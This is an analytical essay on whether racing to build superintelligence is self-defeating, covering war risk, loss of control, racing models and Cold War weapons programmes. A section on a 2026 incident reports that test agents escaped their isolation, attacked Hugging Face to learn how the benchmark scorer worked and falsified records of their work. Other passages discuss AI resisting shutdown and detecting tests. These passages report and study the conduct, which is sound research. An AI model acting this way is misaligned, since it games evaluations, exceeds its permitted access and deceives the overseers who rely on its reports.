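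A race could lead to war because a rival would see an ASI project that might disable its nuclear deterrent as a threat to its existence. China might therefore attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

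Secrecy offers the United States little protection. If foreign spies can penetrate the project, rivals may keep pace by stealing its results, and if they cannot, the rivals have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which a country could race without much risk of war, and reject each. A rival that did not understand the importance of ASI would not attack, but there would also be no reason to race against it. The United States might try to hide its progress, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave anyone time for safety.

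The first of these answers is too quick. Aschenbrenner expected China to mobilise later, once it grasped the stakes, so an advocate could want to use the time before then, though an American crash programme might well shorten it. The second answer is also open to doubt. A government could hide a data centre inside a steelworks that already draws a great deal of power. Both countries could also race under cover of ordinary commercial activity, and arguably they already do, without having gone to war. But the peace so far is weak evidence, because the motive to attack would be greatest when one side seemed about to win.

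If useful commercial systems improve smoothly into ASI, a rival may never see a separate project to attack. The rival would also have to fear American nuclear retaliation, which Katzke and Futerman concede could threaten it as much as an American ASI. Their argument shows that a decisive advantage would give a rival a strong motive for war, but not how likely the rival would be to act on it.

The second danger, loss of control, depends on how severe the loss would be and how probable it is. On severity, it is nearly right that an ASI able to defeat a superpower would threaten its own makers if it escaped. The military advantage could come from weapons the ASI designed, which it would not automatically command after escaping. But Katzke and Futerman expect states to build ASI to act autonomously, because this is part of its military value, and a system that could invent such weapons would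 be dangerous even without them. A milder ASI might multiply a country's output by ten and threaten nobody. Losing control of it might be survivable, but losing the race to build it would be too, so there would be no emergency.

The claim about probability depends on speed. Katzke and Futerman infer that a decisive advantage probably requires extremely rapid progress, because rivals could keep pace with gradual gains. Methods of control that work for one system may then fail for a far more capable one, and researchers would have little time to find new methods. Sotala (2016) likewise explains in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that in a "hard takeoff", AI passes beyond human control within a relatively short time, so getting its values right at the first attempt becomes much more important.

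Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that a leader might also win a decisive advantage through gradual but sustained gains. They think this less likely, because the losing states would see it coming and could intervene or spy, and because gradual gains tend to spread across borders. By contrast, Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) used historical cases to argue that one project could gain such an advantage even if many projects were growing continuously, as in the industrial revolution. He thought a lead of between about four months and three years might be enough, provided that the leader hoarded its innovations and that leaks did not speed up as much as everything else. He later found an important flaw in one of his key arguments.

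Kokotajlo assumed that AI would make technology advance ten to a hundred times faster, so that a century of change would take between one and ten years. If he was right, a decisive advantage doesn't strictly require a sudden jump, but even the gradual route he describes would leave developers little time to learn to control each new system.

The argument about speed is also partly at odds with the argument about war. A rival can attack in time only if it sees ASI coming, while control is hardest if ASI arrives suddenly. One race could still carry both dangers, because a rival might watch data centres being built for years before the systems inside them made a sudden leap to ASI. But the more sudden the leap, the harder it would be for the rival to know when to strike. A defender of racing can therefore fairly answer that the two dangers are unlikely to be at their worst together.

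A larger gap in the argument is that the speed might come mostly from the technology rather than the race. If ASI would bring a sudden leap no matter who built it or how carefully, then the assumption of a decisive advantage implies that building ASI is dangerous, but not that racing to build it is more dangerous than building it carefully. Katzke and Futerman fill this gap by also claiming that competition shifts resources from research on control to research on capability. That claim is about what developers do under pressure, and it doesn't follow from any claim about military advantage.

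The third barrier is domestic power. Whoever controlled the ASI, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other American institutions as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far more likely. In a shorter version of their argument, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Katzke and Futerman ask how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled ASI, and how courts could enforce their rulings against it. An ASI that was safe for democracy would have to refuse unlawful orders, as a good soldier should. They doubt that a hurried, secret project could design one, and they are not sure anyone could.

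Superior force at home does not always bring tyranny. The American armed forces could already overpower every other institution in the country, yet elections continue. One reason is that a president who wanted to turn those forces against the constitution would need the help of many people, who might refuse. Aschenbrenner relied on this point when he argued that perfectly obedient machines could make a Chinese dictatorship permanent. Anyone who accepts his argument has to explain why it would be safe for the American government to have such machines. An advocate of racing can answer that American institutions would at least have a chance of restraining them, while power in China is already concentrated. That would be a reason to prefer an American ASI to a Chinese one, but it would not show that having either is better than having no ASI at all.

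The argument about domestic power also depends on more than Katzke and Futerman's two starting assumptions, because a state that became a dictatorship would still have survived as a state. The danger of dictatorship counts against a race only for people who also want to preserve liberal democracy, and it would not deter an official who welcomed the extra power. Aschenbrenner and many other advocates give preserving liberal democracy as their reason for racing.

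An advocate might try to avoid the whole critique by giving up the assumption of a decisive advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, explains why this may not help. The United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents, so it might not be able to impose its will on China even with a large lead in AI. The race could then end in a standoff like the nuclear one, except that both rivals would be better armed and a war between them would be worse. An AI system might also be able to take over or destabilise civilisation without reliably helping any country dominate others. The emergency would be smaller without a decisive advantage, but much of the danger could remain.

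Katzke and Futerman assign no probabilities to their three barriers. If a country had an 80 per cent chance of passing each barrier it reached, it would have about a 51 per cent chance of passing all three. Those are poor odds for a country's survival and freedom, but the race would be self-defeating only if the odds were better without it.

### What is the race for?

The charge also depends on how people describe the aim. Suppose that the aim is to avoid rule by the rival. A race that ended with an uncontrolled ASI destroying both countries would achieve it. If the aim is to remain alive and self-governing, the same race would fail completely. Four possible endings show how much the description matters:

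| How the race ends | Avoid rule by the rival | Preserve the state | Remain alive and self-governing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival wins and rules | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| An uncontrolled ASI takes over | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| The home country wins but becomes a dictatorship | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| The home country wins and stays democratic | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

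Parfit makes a similar point about two people with itchy backs. They do better by scratching each other's backs if each ultimately wants his itch to stop, but worse if each ultimately wants to scratch his own back. In the same way, a country that wants above all to win cannot defeat its purpose by winning, whatever happens afterwards. Mateusz points out that an arms race can leave a country with more power over its rival but worse off than before. Someone who cared only about being ahead would count that as a success.

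People generally want to be ahead, or to avoid Chinese rule, because they fear what that rule would do to their lives and freedom. Walzer likewise defines a supreme emergency as a threat to a community's survival and freedom. A defender of racing can avoid the charge of self-defeat by narrowing the aim to "no rule by the rival", but that aim leaves out the values that made the threat an emergency.

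Critics can also define the aim of a race so broadly that it includes everything worth having, and then almost any policy that sacrifices something will seem to defeat itself. It is fairer to judge the race by the aims its advocates state. Aschenbrenner wrote of the free world's survival, and Mateusz describes the advocates' goal as ensuring that American values dominate the future. An ASI that escaped control and took over would defeat both aims.

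### Self-defeating, outweighed or inconsistent

A race may achieve its aim and still do more harm than good. Suppose, for illustration, that without a race a country has a 20 per cent chance of falling under its rival's rule and a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed by an uncontrolled ASI. Racing lowers the first chance to 10 per cent but raises the second to 20 per cent. If the aim is to remain alive and self-governing, and the two outcomes cannot both happen, the chance of failure rises from 25 to 30 per cent, so the race is self-defeating. If the aim is only to avoid the rival's rule, the race serves its purpose by halving the chance of failure, but someone who also cares about survival may think the added risk of destruction outweighs the benefit.

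Showing that a race defeats its own purpose takes a different argument from showing that it does more harm than good. For the first, a critic has to show that racing makes failure at the race's own aim more likely. For the second, the critic also has to say how bad the possible outcomes are compared with each other. A defender can bring that comparison into the first argument too, by claiming that one way of failing is much worse than another.

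Racing could make sense under different estimates of the risks. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state concerned with its own survival would accept a 10 per cent risk of losing control to avoid a 20 per cent chance of China building ASI. Their assumptions therefore do not make every race self-defeating. They think that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, as their payoff table assumes, but a race can be worse than mutual restraint without defeating its own purpose.

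Inconsistency is a fault in someone's beliefs, not in a policy. An advocate would be inconsistent if he claimed that no army could resist an ASI and also that his own country's army could easily stop one that escaped. Katzke and Futerman call it a "stark irony", and in AI Frontiers a "striking paradox", that the assumptions behind the race also make it so dangerous. But someone can consistently believe that a race is extremely dangerous and that every alternative is worse, as long as they accept that if the power of ASI makes a Chinese victory catastrophic, it makes an American accident catastrophic too.

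## Does racing make loss of control more likely?

The objection's second premise is that dropping safety constraints makes loss of control more likely. Katzke and Futerman's argument from military advantage does not establish this, since ASI might be dangerous at any pace. A critic of racing therefore has to explain how haste or rivalry would increase the risk.

### Why control could fail

Rendall and colleagues point out that when developers train a system by rewarding it for doing what they want, they largely don't know why the system does it. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and the difference may appear only once people use the system. Testing does not fully solve this problem, because leading systems can often detect a test and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

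A misaligned ASI could be dangerous without being hostile or conscious. It could harm people as a side effect, for instance by using up resources they need. It would have reason to seek power and resist being shut down, because power would help it achieve almost any goal and a shutdown would stop it. Rendall and colleagues think it could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. If they are right, developers must notice and correct misalignment before a system becomes superintelligent. Their chance of doing so depends partly on how much time they have and how they use it.

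### How a race could add to the danger

Most simply, a race could add to the danger by leaving less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine that racing doubles the speed of development. Researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaced it, so they could expect to learn less about how to control it.

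Defenders of fast development answer that alignment research depends on advanced models. Results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong systems can do some of the research themselves. If so, slower development would also slow safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts this about the past, comparing a slowdown in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks researchers can now learn so much from current models that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, extra time is most useful when systems are advanced enough to study but not yet too dangerous to control.

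Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that some precautions have little to do with better models. Legislatures need time to debate and pass laws, and China and the United States would need time to negotiate an agreement that removed the motive for a preventive war. A race would not speed up either process.

Racing makes it harder for developers to stop, which reduces the value of the safety research that supporters of a race count on to make it safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its systems stay within the range of capability it knows how to handle. Tests can show that the next system will fall outside that range, but this helps only if the developer then holds back. Much current safety research consists of such tests, including audits for hidden goals.

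Competition could also move people and computing power from safety to capabilities. OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligent systems. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, reportedly broke the promise. This fits their argument but doesn't confirm it, because a company can neglect a safety team for reasons other than competition. A race may also attract so much money that safety budgets grow even as their share of spending shrinks. The risk would still rise if capabilities outgrew the methods for controlling them.

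A third danger is secrecy. Developers in a race have reason to hide their research from competitors, but hiding it prevents legislators, outside scientists and the public from judging whether the developers are being careful. Secrecy can also do some good, since it stops reckless developers from copying the research.

Rivalry also makes it harder for countries to cooperate on safety. Rendall and colleagues consider this a serious loss, because nobody knows who will build ASI first. If China and the United States shared their findings on alignment, whichever built ASI first would be more likely to know how to align it.

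Finally, even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and the most optimistic one will go first. If ten developers independently assess a dangerous system, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40 per cent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could have reached the frontier. The problem would exist without a race, but racing makes it worse if it draws in more developers or pushes cautious ones to keep up with the boldest.

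These mechanisms are plausible, but the literature is less independent than it looks. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, treats it as a "central assumption" that racing increases the risks, and cites earlier works for support. Both men also co-wrote the paper by Rendall and colleagues, which cites *Against racing to AGI*. Both papers also cite one of those earlier works, a mathematical model from 2013.

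### A model of cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

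A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader's safety level follows from what the other team stands to gain by overtaking:

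1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is therefore worth almost *s* − *d* to it.
2. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so it can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
3. Overtaking pays only if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

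Whenever the follower overtakes, the leader will cut its own safety to retake first place, because its greater capability lets it win while staying safer than the follower. The two teams keep cutting safety in response to each other until the leader's safety falls to *d*/*e*, where the follower gains nothing by cutting further. If *d*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution and still win. This agrees with the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for the leading team, although they leave out most of the working.

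For example, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth almost 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, to the follower, so it doesn't make that cut. If enmity rose to 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80 per cent. With enmity at 0.5 and a lead of 0.5 or more, there would be no risk.

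Both teams would do better if they could agree to take every precaution. In the first example, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. The race is therefore collectively self-defeating in Parfit's sense.

The model shows how rivalry could produce a disaster that nobody wants, but it cannot show that rivalry does so in practice. Armstrong and colleagues assume that cutting safety makes a team faster. If many precautions slowed a team only slightly, developers would have less reason to drop them. The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe if it takes enough care, so all the risk in the model comes from competition. If even the most careful developer would face a 30 per cent chance of disaster, the race would cause only part of the danger.

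### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. A team has a strong reason to cut corners on safety if it knows a rival is close behind. It has less reason if it doesn't know where any team stands, because a small cut would seldom change who wins. The table below applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random from a given range.

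| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Total ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives. But the last column shows that it can be safer for teams to know about each other than for each to know only about itself. The warning in the paper's summary that more information means more danger is therefore too simple, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper.

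The model also leaves out luck, since the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) gave the weaker of two states some chance of finishing first. They call a race "decisive" when a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous in their model, because a small cut in safety then increases a state's chance of winning by more.

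Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Overall, open information about both sides is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. The researchers expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one. Openness might therefore add to the risk if ASI comes from steadily enlarging today's systems, but it should help if ASI depends on unpredictable discoveries.

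*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) extended earlier models to a race that unfolds over time. In its model, states gradually learn how to use a technology safely, and each must decide whether to deploy it now or wait. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A more hostile state that is only somewhat behind may deploy it before it is safe, because that is its only chance to win. In that case, the shared risk falls if the state catches up. This complicates the earlier finding that a larger lead makes the leader safer, and it matters to anyone who hopes an American lead would let the United States slow down.

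Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can fail to reduce the overall risk, or even increase it. When researchers make a technology safer, states may deploy versions that they would otherwise have thought too dangerous, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. This weakens the case for sharing safety research between rivals, but only for technologies that states would not have deployed without that research.

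### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, on a benchmark of hacking skill. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this.

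OpenAI let three outside researchers study what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace the trouble to agents that had received impossible tasks by mistake. These agents looked for a way to trick the program that scored the test. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

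The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks, yet they joined it. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. Others worked on falsifying the records of what they had done, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. Much of this effort targeted a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put in place.

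This was a temporary loss of control on a small scale. The agents pursued a high score by means their developers had not intended, and for a time nobody at the company could stop them. Amodei accepts that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He adds that less serious incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent more such incidents.

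It is much less clear that racing was to blame. A company in less of a hurry might have isolated its agents better or noticed sooner what they were doing. But the benchmark's designers did not mean to include impossible tasks, and it is hard to tell in advance whether tasks like these can be done. A careful company with no rivals could have made the same mistakes with a new kind of system.

The investigation could not settle this. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, focusing on one week in July and on what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans for preventing a repeat. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

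METR, the non-profit evaluator that ran the investigation, has since called for inquiries into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. The interviews could reveal whether anyone had asked for more time or better safeguards and been refused because of a competitor.

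### Faster research at Anthropic

METR also studied how fast AI is advancing inside Anthropic. Its staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier rate.

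The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses put the ratio between 1.1 and 2.9, and it is 1.4 for all developers' models combined. The evidence therefore suggests that progress has sped up, but it is very uncertain by how much.

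If progress has doubled in speed, researchers have about half as long to study each level of capability, as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example. But METR guesses that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from AI itself, which now does part of the research. The acceleration would then be mainly an effect of better tools, though competition may be one reason the company uses those tools to go faster. The same tools could also speed up safety research. They may help it less if they are best at tasks with a clear measure of success, since it is often hard to measure whether a system is safe.

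Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed. It warned that much of the removed material could be read in several ways, so publishing it might not have ended the uncertainty.

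The cuts are direct evidence that competition makes safety-relevant information harder to obtain. It is less clear whether they made loss of control more likely. Anthropic may have been protecting its lead, but it may also have slowed the race by withholding methods that would have helped its competitors go faster.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that, despite the faster pace, the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

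### Cause or coincidence?

The events of 2026 show that AI was advancing quickly while developers were failing to control some of their systems, but they don't show that any particular lapse resulted from a decision to beat a rival. More capable agents are better at getting around safeguards, so fast progress could have led to the Hugging Face attack even if OpenAI had no competitors. And if progress is fast because of AI-assisted research, a company might keep up much the same pace without a race.

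The best evidence that competition matters comes from AI developers themselves. Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He wants companies to slow gains in capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. He hopes to do this through coordination, so that developers need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. He evidently expects that a company that slowed down alone would be at a commercial disadvantage. He is well placed to know, but he also has a stake, since his company would benefit if its competitors slowed down.

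Anthropic's record can look like a demonstration of the problem, because the company was moving about twice as fast as before even though its chief executive, Amodei, thinks the industry is moving too fast. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Amodei made his appeal on 12 September, while METR was still at work in the company. But METR finished less than seven weeks later, which was too soon to judge whether Anthropic would act on the appeal.

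Better evidence would come from comparing developers under different degrees of pressure, or the same developer before and after a rival's breakthrough. If safety testing became shorter whenever a competitor was about to release a model, and incidents followed, the pattern would be hard to explain as coincidence. Company records could also show that managers had overruled safety staff to meet a deadline. Companies in a race prefer to keep such records private, so the lack of published proof is only weak evidence that racing is harmless.

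Most of the recent evidence concerns American companies, which compete with each other as well as with China, and a race between states would be different. A government that took charge of the American effort could merge the teams, and Armstrong and colleagues found that having fewer teams usually lowers the risk. But it might also raise enmity, since a state that fears conquest has more to lose than a company that fears losing market share. The evidence from companies therefore suggests what might go wrong in a national race but doesn't show how large the effect would be.

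### Would the risk be low at any pace?

Some sceptics think racing would add little danger because there is little danger to begin with. A few doubt that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace. Rendall and colleagues credit the philosopher David Thorstad with perhaps one of the strongest arguments against such an intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that returns may diminish, with each gain taking more computing power and data than the last. Others point out that even brilliant inventions must go through procurement and production before they change the world. If any of this keeps progress slow, people will have time to notice and correct their mistakes.

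Others expect ASI but doubt that it would be hostile to human interests. Some of them suggest that a sufficiently intelligent system would adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would reach the same moral views, and that an ASI might understand morality without acting on it.

James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. This is a fair objection to detailed stories of how an ASI would seize power, but as Rendall and colleagues answer, a threat can be hard to imagine and still be real. People found it hard to conceive of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a danger.

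Expert opinion is divided. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. In the same year Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that misaligned AI might seek power and found it hard to be extremely confident either that this poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Both judgements predate the Hugging Face attack, which makes it harder to believe that AI systems will do what their developers intend. However, the attack did little damage, and the agents did not try to take over anything beyond the test and the systems around it.

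The sceptics' view can matter even if they are not certain of it. Suppose racing would add 30 percentage points to the chance of losing control if control is hard, and nothing if it is easy. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that control is easy should expect racing to add 3 points, and someone who is 50 per cent sure should expect it to add 15. If racing also cut the chance of a rival's victory by 10 points, and that victory would be as bad as losing control, the first person would have reason to race and the second would have reason not to.

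Scepticism about losing control may rest on doubts about how powerful AI will become. Those doubts weaken the case for an emergency as much as they weaken the objection to racing. A defender of racing therefore has to argue that even a very powerful ASI would be easy to control, however much its developers rushed.

Extreme pessimists can also think that pace matters little. If nobody could control an ASI no matter how long they prepared, racing would not be the cause of losing control, but there would be a strong reason not to build ASI at all.

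## What harm did Cold War crash weapons programmes do to the countries that ran them?

Nobody has yet run a national race to ASI. The closest precedents are the weapons programmes that the United States and the Soviet Union ran during the Cold War, when each government feared it might not survive if the other took the lead. Both governments' programmes injured or endangered many of the people they were meant to protect.

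These injuries count against racing only if the race caused them. Some came from haste, others from secrecy or scientific error, and some might have happened at any speed because the materials were so dangerous. It also matters whether officials knowingly left out a safeguard, because if they did, we can ask what they gained.

### Hanford and the Green Run

Hanford, in Washington state, was the world's first plutonium factory. Its reactors turned uranium into plutonium, which workers extracted by dissolving the used fuel in acid. This released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that collects in the thyroid gland. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the simplest safeguard was to let the fuel cool before dissolving it. Waiting an extra 80 days, or ten half-lives, cuts the iodine by a factor of about 1,000, but it also delays the plutonium.

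Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which investigated these programmes for the US government in the 1990s. (A curie is roughly the radioactivity of a gram of radium.) Managers' wartime haste contributed to the releases, as did ignorance. Scientists knew little about how to prevent them and did not yet know that people would take in most of the iodine through milk from cows on contaminated pasture.

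In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Hanford plant, and its safety advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". Hanford let its fuel cool for longer and in 1948 began to fit scrubbers, which removed about 90 per cent of the iodine from the exhaust. By 1949 daily emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak. Plutonium production still increased dramatically with the onset of the Cold War, according to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*, so the plant could be both safer and more productive once it had time to adapt.

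The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the US Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. Hanford's emissions were by then too low to practise on, because airborne instruments could not detect them more than two miles away. So on 3 December 1949, in an experiment called the Green Run, Hanford's staff dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, instead of the usual 90 to 100, and left the scrubbers off. About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped, almost certainly more than on any other day in the plant's history. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, puts the total release of radioactive material at almost 28,000 curies.

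The weather did not meet the plan's requirements, but the staff went ahead with the release, and the plume hung over the area for several days. Some plants carried up to 400 times the level of radioactivity that scientists then thought would harm livestock if it persisted. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, judged the risk to people negligible, but reported that his safety staff would resist another release.

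The experiment seems to have achieved little. ACHRE found no mention of it in the Air Force's secret histories of atomic intelligence. A 1952 AEC report on detection methods mentioned it only in a list of times a certain instrument had been used, and relied on Hanford's routine surveys instead. Officials had suspended existing safeguards for the experiment because of a fear of the Soviet Union that was reasonable in itself.

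Secrecy added to the risk, because people downwind never had the chance to stay indoors or change what they ate. During the war General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, refused to let Hanford practise an evacuation because it would compromise security. In 1946 a Hanford biologist, escorted by security agents, visited local farms disguised as a Department of Agriculture official so that he could measure the iodine in animals' thyroids without their owners finding out. The Defense Department later objected to a pamphlet on how Hanford reduced its contamination, because the Soviet Union might use the same methods to hide its plants. The Green Run stayed secret until 1986, and the government did not admit its intelligence purpose until 1993, according to Mark Goodman, who studied the intentional releases.

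It is less certain how many of them became ill. CDC's *HTDS Guide* describes a study of 3,440 people who were young children when the releases were highest. Those with higher estimated doses had no more thyroid disease than those with lower ones. Any increase in disease was probably too small for the best available methods to detect, though the study doesn't prove that the iodine did no harm. Local people had reason to distrust the government by then, and ACHRE doubted that some of them would believe any government-funded study.

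### Mayak and the Kyshtym explosion

The Mayak works in the southern Urals, the Soviet counterpart to Hanford, opened in 1948. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* reports that until 1953 its workers received an average of around 200 milligrays or more of external radiation a year. In the plant's last 20 years the average was at most 5. Some workers accumulated as much as 10,000 milligrays over their careers, and workers had no personal breathing protection in the years when they inhaled the most plutonium. Mayak also discharged radioactive waste into the Techa River. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* reports that 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream in 1950.

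Haste seems partly to blame, since workers' doses were highest when the Soviet Union was rushing to build its first bombs and catch up with the United States. Better knowledge of radiation may also explain some of the later fall in doses.

On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste exploded near the town of Kyshtym, which gave the accident its name, after the tank's cooling system failed. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* puts the release at about 740 petabecquerels, or 20 million curies. About a tenth of this formed a cloud that, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), drifted 300 to 350 kilometres north-east within 11 hours. The designers evidently knew that the waste needed cooling, since they had built a system for it. It is harder to blame haste for the system's failure, because the plant had been running for nine years and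 the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

Secrecy made the consequences worse. Officials did not start evacuating the surrounding countryside until a week after the accident. They moved people out of the most contaminated villages within ten days, but those people received estimated external doses of 650 to 1,300 milligrays, several times what a Mayak worker received in one of the plant's worst years. According to the Environment & Society Portal, officials made farmers slaughter their animals and bury their crops, and eventually emptied and demolished more than 20 villages with over 11,000 inhabitants, without ever explaining why. The regional press speculated that the strange colours in the sky had been polar lights. Zhores Medvedev, one of the first qualified scientists to tell the world about the accident, wrote his book about it in exile in Britain, as Understanding Society's *Soviet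 nuclear disasters* (2019) notes.

The authorities were much quicker to protect workers the programme needed than the farmers nearby. Mayak's workers lived in a closed city a few kilometres from the plant. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Kyshtym Explosion* describes how guards at the gates turned away contaminated vehicles and kept out the soldiers and temporary workers who were cleaning up. Managers also spent 11 million roubles persuading residents that the city was safe, and valued employees stopped leaving. The authorities therefore knew how to limit people's exposure.

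### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off its largest nuclear explosion, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the bomb yielded 15 megatons, about 1,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Its planners had expected 6. Fallout reached inhabited islands more than 100 miles away. The popular explanation is that the scientists underestimated the yield and the wind then changed.

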